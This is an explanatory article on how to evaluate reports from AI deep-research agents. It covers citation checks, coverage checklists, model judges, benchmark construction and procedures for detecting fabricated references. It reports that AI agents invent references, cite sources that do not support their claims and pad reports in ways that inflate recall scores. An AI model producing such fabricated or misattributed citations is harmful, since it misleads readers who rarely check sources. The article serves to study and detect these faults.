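# Evaluating AI-written research reports for substance rather than polish

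## What a research report has to get right

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity each offer one, and other developers publish open-source versions. People use them for market analysis, policy briefs and reviews of scientific literature. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 100 PhD-level tasks for testing such systems, reports that an agent can compress hours of desk research into minutes. Judging the result takes longer. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for evaluating deep-research reports, notes that an open question has no answer key and that two experts who research it will write different reports that may be equally good.

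### From question to cited report

Older systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches some passages from documents and a language model answers from them. A deep-research agent works in a loop, deciding what to look for next as it goes. It starts with a plan. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes planning as splitting a hard question into simpler ones. The agent can write all the sub-questions at once, which is fast, or one at a time, so that each can build on the last answer. ChatGPT shows users its plan and lets them change it before the research starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

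Searching and reading are separate steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal agent with two tools for gathering evidence. One takes a query and returns a ranked list of titles, URLs and short snippets. The other takes a URL and returns the text of the page. Some agents rely on the snippets and never open the page, an error that Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. A citation in a finished report therefore doesn't prove that the agent read the source.

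The agent keeps notes between steps. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally describes these notes as a state, which holds the agent's plan, the evidence so far and its working documents. At each step, the agent chooses one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), receives an output and updates the state. After the last step, it writes the report from the final state, so a mistake in the notes passes into the report.

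Notes are more likely to pick up errors when they pass through several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied open-source systems in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations and an orchestrator assembles the final text. They sampled each agent's output in one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and had GPT-5 mini compare it with the material that agent had received. Snippets from a single page were faulty in 3.8% of cases. The researcher's notes, which merge several pages, were faulty in 70.8%, counting missing citations as well as invented content. The researcher also ran on a smaller model than the orchestrator, so the difficulty of merging may explain only part of the gap. The percentages are rough, since GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

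In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), the agents that read pages tag every snippet with an identifier, and a writer agent turns the identifiers into a bibliography at the end. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a separate citation agent in Anthropic's Claude Research, and *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a final review agent that makes sure every claim has a source. A late citation step can repair omissions, but an agent that looks for a source after the sentence is written may choose one that covers the same topic but doesn't support the claim.

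A literature-review agent applies the same loop to scholarly papers and differs mainly in where it looks. The system that the research institute Ai2 describes in *Now in Nature* (2026) searches a fixed collection of 45 million open-access papers. The agent in *DeepSurvey* (2026) starts with a few papers from the index Semantic Scholar, follows their citations backwards and forwards, discards off-topic papers, and then reads each remaining paper in full to note its methods, assumptions and limitations. A reference from such an index is easy to look up, but omissions do more harm than in a general web report because researchers build on the review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, warns that a missed competing method or a misattributed result spreads unnoticed into later work. The same survey finds that the two kinds of agent are converging on one design.

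### Why readers miss the errors

A language model writes unsupported sentences in the same assured prose as supported ones. Ben Avraham and colleagues call it the "Mirage of Synthesis" when good writing and tidy citations hide faulty facts and reasoning. Working links add to the effect, but they show only that a page exists. Readers still have to read the page to know whether it supports the sentence. OpenAI leaves that work to the user, saying that its reports include citations or links "so you can verify the information".

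Users seldom check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT's users checked the most, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high, even with a system whose references were less accurate. The study looked at chatbot answers, and people may take more care with a long report that they need for a decision. Professional readers are not obviously more careful, though. Of 30 peer reviewers surveyed in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

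Sources can persuade readers who don't open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people became more confident in their answers when the AI's response came with sources. Those who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI, although some still trusted it too much.

Checking is also slow. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that an AI system can write a literature review in moments, but checking its reliability may mean reading the original sources. The graduate students who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence, even with the relevant material already in front of them. At that pace, a report with 40 claims would take nearly seven hours to check.

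Even patient experts miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers included some claims whose accuracy they already knew, without telling the specialists which ones. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so wrongly rejecting sound claims can explain at most about half of the mistakes, and the rest were errors the specialists failed to catch.

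### Seven properties that can fail separately

A claim is one checkable factual statement in a report, and a reference is the work or web page that a citation points to. Checking claims against references catches only some faults. The table lists seven separate things that a reader may want from a report. Its invented examples all concern whether banning phones in schools raises pupils' exam results.

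| Property | How it can fail in an otherwise sound report |
|---|---|
| The reference exists | The report gives the right number of schools with a ban and cites a journal article that nobody wrote. |
| The source supports the claim | The report correctly says that most teachers favour a ban and cites a real study that looked only at exam results. |
| The claim is true | The report says that the country has no national ban, as the cited ministry page does, but parliament passed one last month. |
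| The report covers the answer | Every statement is right, but the report leaves out primary schools, which the question named. |
| The report synthesises its sources | The report describes one study that found a gain and another that found none, and never asks why they differ. |
| The report adds something new | The report weighs the studies well and arrives at the conclusion of a review from last year. |
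| The text reads well | The findings are sound, but they fill one unbroken block of text with the conclusion in the middle. |

A fabricated reference is one to a work that does not exist, while a misattributed citation is one to a real source that does not support the report's claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports in which 10–20% of claims could not be confirmed from their citations, includes an example of each. One report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, but the evaluators could not find the page it cited, either online or in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive does not hold every page, so this is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof. Another report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November.

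The first two properties are linked, because a work that does not exist cannot support a claim. Factual correctness is separate and means that a claim is true and current, whatever its source says. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. An agent can report such a source faithfully and still mislead the reader. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for the belief that accurate citations make a report accurate.

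Coverage is the share of the points a good answer needs that the report contains. Checking a report sentence by sentence can't reveal poor coverage, because the problem is what the report leaves out. According to Yu and colleagues, one cause is that as an agent's notes grow, it follows side issues and loses track of what the user asked.

Synthesis means comparing, weighing and reconciling sources to reach a conclusion that no single source states. An agent fails at this when it finds two conflicting sources and simply follows the one it found first, which Yu and colleagues also list among the typical errors. Huang and colleagues observe that a conclusion that draws on five papers often has no citation of its own. A strict citation checker may therefore mark it as unsupported, even though it would pass a report that only paraphrases one source per sentence.

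Novelty is the one property many readers don't need. A minister who wants a summary of the evidence on phone bans does not need a new theory. Shi and colleagues expect new hypotheses only from a more ambitious class of system, the AI scientist, and not from agents that write reports. They also list telling novelty from hallucination as an open problem, since a new idea and a fabricated one both lack a source.

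Presentation covers a report's fluency, organisation and formatting, but not its content. Readers notice it first, and it is some guide to the report's other qualities, though a weaker one than it seems. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks. Kimi Researcher, running the model Kimi K3, wrote the most readable reports, scoring 74.5 out of 100 for readability against 66.6 for LongCat-DeepResearch, but LongCat led by about 12 points in both reasoning and synthesis. Across all nine systems, the three with the most readable reports also had the three highest totals, and Qwen Deep Research came last in both readability and total score. Some of this agreement arises because readability makes up a fifth of the total. Going by these figures, bad writing is a fair sign that a report is weak in other ways, but readability does little to distinguish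 between strong systems.

### Rubrics and model judges

Because checking by hand takes so long, most evaluations rely on two tools. One is a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, for marking a report. Wu and colleagues use 1,099 criteria for their 40 tasks, and people reviewed and fixed these criteria before marking began. For a market analysis, a criterion might be whether the report states the population and assumptions behind its spending estimate, and the report would get a mark from 1 to 5 on it.

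A model judge is a language model that marks reports. Given the question, the report and the criteria, it returns a score and a reason for each criterion. Wu and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 as their main judge. Such a judge can mark hundreds of reports, but it has quirks that a careful human marker would try to avoid. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of two reports shown side by side, the judge's choice of the better one changed in 6.5% of comparisons.

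A judge's ability to look things up matters as much as its ability to read well. A judge that has only the report can tell whether the text is clear and mentions the points on a list, but it can't check whether a reference exists or whether a law changed last month. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this a capability mismatch and argue that an evaluator needs the same search tools as the agent it evaluates.

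### An example report

Suppose a deep-research agent has answered the question about phone bans, and an expert has spent hours checking every claim and reference. The expert has also compared the report with a checklist of 20 points that a good answer should contain. The report, the checklist and all the numbers are invented for this example.

| What the expert counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims in the report | 40 |
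| Claims with one citation each | 32 |
| Claims with no citation | 8 |
| References | 20 |
| Fabricated references | 1, which carries 2 claims |
| Real references with wrong author details | 1 |
| Cited claims that their source supports | 24 |
| Of those 24, true claims | 21 |
| Of those 24, false or out-of-date claims | 3 |
| True claims among the other 16 | 9 |
| Points on the checklist | 20, of which 10 are essential |
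| Checklist points that the report covers | 13, of which 7 are essential |

Of the other 16 claims, 8 have no citation and 8 cite a source that does not support them, including the two that rest on the fabricated reference. In real reports, a sentence without a citation sometimes relies on one a few lines earlier, and *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, traces such sentences back to the earlier citation. Here the expert found no earlier citation that covers any of the 8 uncited claims.

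## Choosing the questions and listing what a good answer must cover

An evaluator has to choose the questions and decide which points a good answer to each must cover. Two careful evaluators can choose differently enough to change which agent ranks first, so it matters where a benchmark's questions and checklists came from.

### Where the questions come from

Some benchmarks start from requests that people have already made. For *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity sampled 1,000 English requests that users sent to its deep-research agent in September and October 2025. The users had responded to the agent's answers with a thumbs-down or an unhappy reply, which Perplexity took as a sign that the requests were difficult. A language model removed personal details, expanded the requests and dropped those without a clear standard of success. Perplexity then picked 100 tasks to match the mix of subjects on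 its service, and experts reviewed them.

The expansion changes the requests a good deal. One began as a string of keywords about the industrial automation market, including its size, robot adoption and government support. The finished task specifies Saudi Arabia, the years 2015 to 2025 and contracts won by Siemens and ABB, and lists the sources to prefer. This detail makes marking more consistent, but it also means the agent no longer has to guess which country and period matter, as it would if a user typed only keywords. Agents are poor at this. Leading agents met under 68% of the criteria on the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark, which gives missed implicit context as one of the two main reasons.

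Perplexity's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, came first on *DRACO* with 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools scored 59.8%, Gemini Deep Research 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 agent 52.1%. Perplexity also created the test, which is a reason for suspicion, but parts of the task selection worked against its agent. The requests came from dissatisfied Perplexity users, and experts had to revise any task on which the agent scored above 90%. However, the rules for expanding requests may have favored the agent, because they came from a study of which requests succeed on Perplexity.

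ScholarQA-CS2, a test of literature-review agents, also uses real requests: its 100 test questions are ones that users asked about computer science. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) released it as part of the suite *AstaBench*. This approach is still rare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 research benchmarks and lists only two as using real users' queries.

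Experts can write the questions instead, as specialists in 22 fields did for Du and colleagues' 100 tasks. An expert can make a question hard and still make sure it has a defensible answer. *LiveResearchBench* expects a good question to reflect what users need, require current information and mean the same thing to every reader. Its 100 tasks, built to meet these conditions, took over 1,500 hours of work, or about 15 hours each. Experts may also ask what interests them, which isn't always what a minister or a market analyst would ask.

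A cheaper method is to work backwards from a published answer. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 678 peer-reviewed survey papers. A language model read the full text of each survey and wrote a question to which the survey would be the ideal answer. Some questions were a single sentence, while others specified methods and even journals. Each had a cutoff date so that the agent would search the same literature as the human authors. The final benchmark has 100 questions, and each survey's reference list serves as an answer key.

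The agent could find the survey, which would leak the answers. Some models ignored the cutoff date and retrieved it, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it. An agent could still read the survey without citing it, and answers can leak in other ways too.

Other benchmarks work backwards from smaller pieces of research. *DeepScholar-bench* (2025) asks the agent to write the related-work sections of recent papers, which describe earlier research. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) builds the benchmark LiveDRBench by turning papers and public reports into questions, a method the paper calls problem inversion. One type of task asks for every paper that uses a given set of datasets, and another describes a flight incident and asks which one it was. The agent returns a list of claims instead of a report, so the benchmark tests how well it finds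 and combines information separately from how well it writes. OpenAI's agent did best, with an F1 score of 0.55. F1 combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of all the correct claims that it found.

Questions made this way are easy to replace, but they all have answers that someone has already published. A person choosing an agent for policy work learns more from real requests, even if experts have to spend hours deciding what a good answer contains.

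### A fixed collection or the live web

An agent tested on the live web faces the same clutter and changing pages as in ordinary use, but the results are hard to reproduce because a run a month later may find different pages. Agents also use different search engines, so a difference between two scores may have little to do with the models.

A frozen collection gives every agent the same documents on every date and can also show where an agent failed. For *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) built a collection of 1,062 documents that contained every paper on the answer keys. If a report left out one of those papers, either the search had missed it or the model had seen it and not cited it. With the live web, the document might also have been unavailable that day.

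Scores from the two settings are not comparable. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 Max in both. It covered 47.9% of the expected content when it searched a Wikipedia snapshot from July 2026, and 36.5% when it used its own web search. The checklists came from Wikipedia, which probably helped agents that could search nothing else. The snapshot setting also imposed a fixed research procedure and budget, so the snapshot itself may account for only part of the gap.

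Frozen documents also go out of date. *DeepScholar-Bench* warns that expert-made question sets go stale and that models may have seen the answers in training, so it draws on new papers. A frozen collection is useful for finding out why an agent fails or whether a change to it helped. An evaluator choosing between finished products needs to run all the agents on the live web in the same week.

### Making a list of required facts

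Since 2003, TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, has had a procedure for listing the facts an answer must contain, which it calls "information nuggets". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original definition, which requires that an assessor be able to decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains the fact. For the example report, "Phone bans have mixed effects" would be a poor nugget because assessors could disagree about what counts as saying it. "At least one study found no effect on exam results" is better.

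Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how TREC used a language model, GPT-4o, for this work in 2024:

1. **Pool.** The organisers collect documents for each question and keep those that a human assessor or a model judges to be at least related to it.
2. **Merge.** GPT-4o goes through the documents and keeps updating one list, adding new facts and removing repeats. The list can hold 30 facts of up to 12 words each.
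3. **Label.** GPT-4o marks each fact as "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain it, or "okay", meaning that it is useful but optional. The 20 most important facts stay on the list.
4. **Match.** GPT-4o compares every answer with the list and decides whether the answer contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The wording can differ as long as the meaning is the same.

The main score is the fraction of the essential facts on the list that the answer fully contains. A second score is the same fraction for all the facts. Neither score gives credit for partial matches.

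The example report covers 7 of the 10 essential points on its checklist, so it scores 70% on the main measure. It covers 13 of the 20 points overall, or 65%. If it only half made one of those 7 essential points, the main score would fall to 60%.

An answer's score can depend as much on which facts are labeled essential as on which facts are listed. One TREC question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Pradeep and colleagues print five facts from the automatic list, four of them labeled essential. A sample answer fully contains two of those four, so it scores 50%. They also print five facts from a list that human assessors had edited. Only one of those is labeled essential, and the same answer contains it, so it scores 100%. Samples of five exaggerate the difference, but across the full lists, human assessors still labeled fewer facts essential than GPT-4o did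 on the same questions (about 60% versus 66–70%).

Assessors took about 2.5 hours per question to write a list by hand, and about one hour to edit a draft from GPT-4o. To test whether the model could work alone, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 sets of answers using fully automatic scores, and again using edited lists that people had matched to the answers by hand. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With scores averaged over all the questions, the two rankings were close, with a tau of 0.89. When tau was calculated separately for each question, it averaged only 0.49. That average rose to 0.66 when people kept control of the lists and GPT-4o did only the matching.

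Matching is therefore the safer job to give a model. But the answers in this test had at most 400 words, and a point is harder to find in a long report.

### Recall, relevance and padding

ScholarQA-CS2 uses a similar procedure. Claude Opus 4 pools candidate points for each question and merges them into a checklist. The checklist contains only points about substance, not presentation. "Answer recall" measures how much of the checklist an answer covers.

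That restriction keeps good writing from making up for missing content. *DRACO*'s checklists cover both writing and content, and Perplexity's best agent scored 90.3% on presentation but only 67.9% on factual accuracy.

Recall alone favors longer reports, which have more chances to mention a listed point. ScholarQA-CS2 therefore also measures "answer relevance", the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the report and flags the paragraphs that don't. Hwang and colleagues explain that in early tests, deep-research systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

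Suppose the example report has 20 paragraphs, 18 of which address phone bans and exam results. The agent adds ten paragraphs about phones and young people in general, covering sleep, bullying and the history of the smartphone. Two of the new paragraphs happen to mention points that were missing.

| | Original report | With ten more paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist points covered | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
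| Answer recall | 65% | 75% |
| Paragraphs that address the question | 18 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Answer relevance | 90% | 67% |

The average of recall and relevance falls from 77.5% to about 71%, but an evaluator who looks only at recall would conclude that the report had improved by ten points. If the agent had added only the two useful paragraphs, recall would also have reached 75%, and relevance would have risen to 91%.

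The relevance score also has a loophole. It counts paragraphs regardless of length, so a page-long digression in one paragraph lowers the score no more than a single stray sentence in its own paragraph.

Padding doesn't always raise coverage. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lengthened 30 financial reports by 40% with text from unrelated research and, in another test, repeated some of their paragraphs. Neither change detectably affected coverage, although 30 reports are too few to rule out effects of up to about three points. The added text was either off topic or already present, so it had little chance of matching anything new on the checklist. *RubricAtlas* did not test loosely related material like the ten paragraphs above, which an agent rewarded for coverage would be likely to write.

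A count of points also doesn't show how they are spread across the question. The example report could cover 13 points by touching on every part of the question or by treating two parts thoroughly. Huang, Yan and colleagues measure breadth and depth separately. A model builds a tree of topics by following links from a Wikipedia article, up to three steps away. Each link in the tree becomes a criterion, which the report meets if it explains how the two linked topics are related.

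"Breadth" is how well a report covers the main branches, and "depth" is how far it follows chains of related facts within them. Claude Opus 5 led the 16 agents, with 53.1% for breadth, 61.9% for depth and 57.0% for overall coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues asked three experts to rate 72 reports. The overall coverage score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of criteria. This suggests that experts notice how a report's coverage is distributed as well as how much it covers.

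### Criteria taken from expert writing

Experts can also decide what belongs on the checklist. For each *DRACO* task, one specialist spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting the criteria with help from a language model, and a second specialist reviewed them. The final checklists average 39 criteria. About half concern specific facts, and some carry negative weights for serious errors such as dangerous medical advice.

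*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from articles that experts have already written. It has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, or about 71 per task, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark. Software extracted the criteria from the articles and checked them, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours on review, or around two and a half minutes per criterion. For *ResearchRubrics*, experts wrote more than 2,500 criteria from scratch, and the criteria and questions together took over 2,800 hours.

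The criteria fall into three groups: information recall, analysis and presentation. Only information recall measures coverage in the narrow sense, so its score is a better measure of coverage than the total. The agent may not consult the source article, so it has to find the same information independently. This is still hard for current systems. The company Mercor runs a slightly smaller version of the test, and the best score on its *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard was 56.1% in August 2026.

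Part of the missing 44% may be due to the method rather than the agents. An article contains what its authors found interesting, and a different expert would have included other things. To measure this variation, Wang and colleagues analysed 3,079 Chinese financial reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, they listed the analytical questions that experts repeatedly address, such as whether a company's advantage over its competitors can last. A typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type.

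They then rescored ten agents using only the questions that one source report supported. The agents' average score rose by 10.5 points, probably because the tasks came from the same reports and pointed the agents towards the same questions. The agents' ranking also changed, and agreed only moderately with the original (a tau of 0.60). Combining reports greatly improves coverage, with three reports covering 79% of the questions for a type and ten covering 96%.

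These percentages are measured against the combined list, which a model compiled. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the links between source reports and listed questions and found that 78% were faithful. Even so, a checklist drawn from one article is better described as a test of agreement with that article than of completeness.

### Matching a human bibliography

The easiest way to measure coverage without a list of facts is to count how many of a published survey's references appear in the agent's report. *ReportBench* defines precision as the share of the agent's references that are also in the survey, and recall as the share of the survey's references that the agent found. Neither metric measures whether a source supports a claim.

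In July 2025, OpenAI's agent had a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3%, and Gemini's agent had 14.5% and 3.6%. OpenAI's recall was bound to be low, because its reports cited about ten works and the surveys cite 153 on average. Even if all ten had been in the survey, recall would have been under 7%. Gemini's agent cited more than three times as many works as OpenAI's but had almost the same recall. Li, Zeng and colleagues treat recall as secondary, because many references in a survey support the same statement and a good report doesn't need them all.

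A low match can also mean that the agent made different but reasonable choices. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, tested this with eight planned research projects on subjects such as black hole mergers and the alignment of galaxies. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic searched the literature and chose up to 50 important papers. Students who didn't know the project gave a short description of it to three AI systems from mid-2025, each of which could suggest up to 50 papers. The researcher who had chosen the papers then marked the AI systems' suggestions as relevant or irrelevant.

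The experts chose 194 papers in total. For every system, at most 6% of the papers on its list or the experts' list were on both.

| System (mid-2025) | Papers suggested | Also chosen by the expert | Relevant, including those the expert chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 (8%) | 135 (62%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 (11%) | 137 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 (3%) | 168 (52%) |

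The experts' bibliographies included 11% of the papers ChatGPT Deep Research suggested, but when the same experts looked at the suggested papers themselves, they judged 87% to be good. Measuring precision by overlap with the bibliographies would have been wrong about roughly three quarters of the suggestions.

A researcher would have needed both the agent's list and the experts'. ChatGPT Deep Research missed 176 of the 194 papers that the experts considered most important. The AI systems seemed to choose papers that matched the keywords in the project description, while the experts also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields.

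The real overlap was probably somewhat higher than these figures. The researchers used categories such as "review" and "recent", and counted a match only if the human and the AI had put the paper in the same category. Wrong bibliographic details may have hidden other matches. Of the 641 AI suggestions that the experts hadn't chosen, 22 did not exist and 408 were real papers with at least one wrong detail, often the title. Also, only one expert judged relevance for each project.

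Newer models get the details right but don't necessarily choose the same papers as a human. In July 2026, the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It suggested 44 papers, including four of the expert's 14. The much older ChatGPT-4o had also matched four. The 40 papers that the expert had not chosen were all real and correctly described. One project isn't conclusive, but the result is consistent with Hell and colleagues' view that literature searches are partly subjective.

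### Finding the right sources and using them well

An agent can leave something out because it never found the source or because it found the source but didn't use it. Chaganti's study separates these two causes from each other and from faithfulness, which here means the share of cited claims that the cited source supports.

The study used a small model, Qwen3-4B, running on a laptop. Each of its 63 tasks came from the title and abstract of a recent paper, and the answer key was the list of works that paper cited, about 18 on average. Chaganti gave the model either the papers its own search had found or the correct papers from the answer key. Chaganti also varied the length of the extract the model saw from each paper, from 400 to 1,500 characters.

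| Papers supplied | Characters shown per paper | Cited claims that the source supports | Expected papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 45% | 40% |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 58% | 40% |
| Correct papers | 400 | 37% | 63% |
| Correct papers | 1,500 | 58% | 60% |

Longer extracts made the model's claims more faithful, whichever papers it had, but did not increase the share of expected papers it cited. That share depended on the search, which found less than half of the expected papers even though all of them were in the collection. Removing or rewriting weak claims afterwards made the reports more faithful but no more complete.

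A report can therefore support its claims well but rely on the wrong sources. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each paper, the two kinds of report were equally faithful, so a citation checker would not have distinguished them. Chaganti recommends first showing the model more of each source, because this takes few resources, and then improving the search.

Search was not the only obstacle to coverage, because even when the model was given all the correct papers, it left about 40% of them uncited. Some of those uncited papers may have been dispensable, since the answer key was a single human bibliography with the weaknesses described above. Faithfulness scores came from a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. When a second such model did the scoring, longer extracts again helped, but the two kinds of report scored only roughly the same at 1,500 characters.

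Larger agents seem to have the same trouble searching. Java and colleagues worked out the smallest set of searches that each LiveDRBench question needs. OpenAI's agent covered 66% of them, Perplexity's 52% and Gemini's 47%. Agents that explored more separate lines of search also tended to score higher. These agents date from 2025, so the comparison is worth repeating with models from late 2026.

### What the checklist itself misses

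A model that writes a checklist from memory can include only what it knows. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such checklists tend to list general qualities like clarity and relevance and leave out the specialised facts that decide whether an answer is good. They instead have an agent research the question first and then write criteria from what it finds. One of their criteria requires an answer to cover at least two efficient versions of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. Their evidence is indirect, because they used the checklists to train models and did not count the points each method missed.

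Even when a checklist is based on prior research, the model writing it still decides which findings matter. Claude Opus 4.8 built the questions and checklists for *DRBench Pro* from Wikipedia pages, and Claude Opus 5 then came first. To test for favouritism, Huang, Yan and colleagues had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the cases. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. All four agents compared lost at least 12 points. A coverage score of 57% can therefore be interpreted only in relation to the checklist used. The order of the agents is more dependable, but a lead of a few points may depend on who wrote the checklist.

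TREC's pooling offers some protection because it draws facts from many documents rather than one model's memory. The checklist will still lack any fact that no document in the pool contains. An agent that reports such a fact gets no credit, and under ScholarQA-CS2's relevance measure it could lose marks if the judge considers the paragraph off topic. One safeguard is to have experts review the points that agents raised but the checklist lacks, and add the good ones before the final scoring. Every report must then be marked again with the longer list.

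Checklists also go out of date. Suppose an expert writes the phone-ban checklist in spring, including the point that the country has no national ban, and parliament passes one in autumn. An agent that reports the new law now loses a point, while an agent that relies on an old ministry page gains one. *ReportBench* avoids this by putting a cutoff date in every question, which works for surveys of past research but not for questions about current law. For questions about current affairs, an expert has to review the checklist shortly before each round of testing.

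## Checking that the cited works exist

Software can do most of this check because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. The references it can't find are harder to judge. A missing record may point to a fabricated reference, but it may also mean that the source is obscure or that the software misread a line.

### Four kinds of bad reference

Fabricated references often contain true details. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells detection software, found the citations by scanning 4,841 of the conference's papers, and its staff confirmed each one. They appeared in 53 papers, all of which had passed review by three to five experts.

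Ansari judged that 66 of the 100 citations were completely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. Four gave a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no real paper. Only one person classified the citations, and the categories overlap. The procedure gave every citation a second category, which guaranteed Ansari's result that all 100 combined several faults.

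Someone checking a report needs to divide bad references slightly differently, because each kind calls for a different response. The first three examples below come from Ansari's data.

| Kind | Example | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented reference | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal | No record of the title, and an identifier that leads nowhere |
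| Blend of real and invented details | A paper on "few-shot learning" with a working number from arXiv, a large preprint server | The number leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
| Real work with wrong details | A paper on testing reasoning, with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year | The title matches one real paper, but the other details don't |
| Link that once worked | A ministry page that has since moved | The link fails, but a web archive holds an old copy |

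The first two references are fabricated, because no single work fits either description. The third is only faulty, since a reader can still find the work. The fourth is an ordinary broken link.

Researchers differ on when a faulty reference counts as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated if its title is real but all its authors are wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) uses "fabricated" only for a reference that names no indexed paper. Two studies of the same references could therefore report different rates of fabrication.

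### The procedure

1. Extract every reference and split it into title, authors, year, venue and identifier.
2. Open the identifier or link and compare the work it leads to with the reference.
3. Look up the title, authors and year in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
4. If no record matches, search for the title more widely, allowing for misspellings, missing subtitles and translations.
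5. Give whatever is left to a person.

Errors in extracting citations can make real works appear not to exist. An early version of İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. İlter then reread the same bibliographies from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs. Among other faults, the first audit's software had captured stray text after valid DOIs (the permanent codes that publishers register for articles), so real DOIs failed the check. None of the 939 "phantom" citations was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Evaluators should export an agent's report with its links intact wherever possible and avoid working from a PDF.

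The second step requires more than a working identifier. Ansari found that 33 of the 100 NeurIPS citations, counting second categories, had an identifier that led to an unrelated work. A reviewer who clicked on one would have seen a real paper and might have looked no further. A bad DOI also doesn't prove that a citation was fabricated. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch found that the DOI was the least accurate field in the bibliographic entries that language models generate.

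A dead link to a web page may have worked once, so it needs a further check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. They call the link stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it has none. They leave out pages that block automated visitors, as many academic publishers' sites do, because nearly all of these pages open normally in a browser.

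Matching a reference to a database record requires a rule for how much the two may differ. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores each match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for title similarity, 20 for author overlap and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more confirms the reference, so one with the right title and year but entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and passes.

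*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which the title, authors, identifier, venue and year must all match the record. It allows different ways of writing a name, and changes of venue or year between a preprint and its published version. Any other mismatch makes the reference "fake", so a wrong coauthor gets the same label as an invented paper. It is safer to keep the strict comparison but report the two faults separately.

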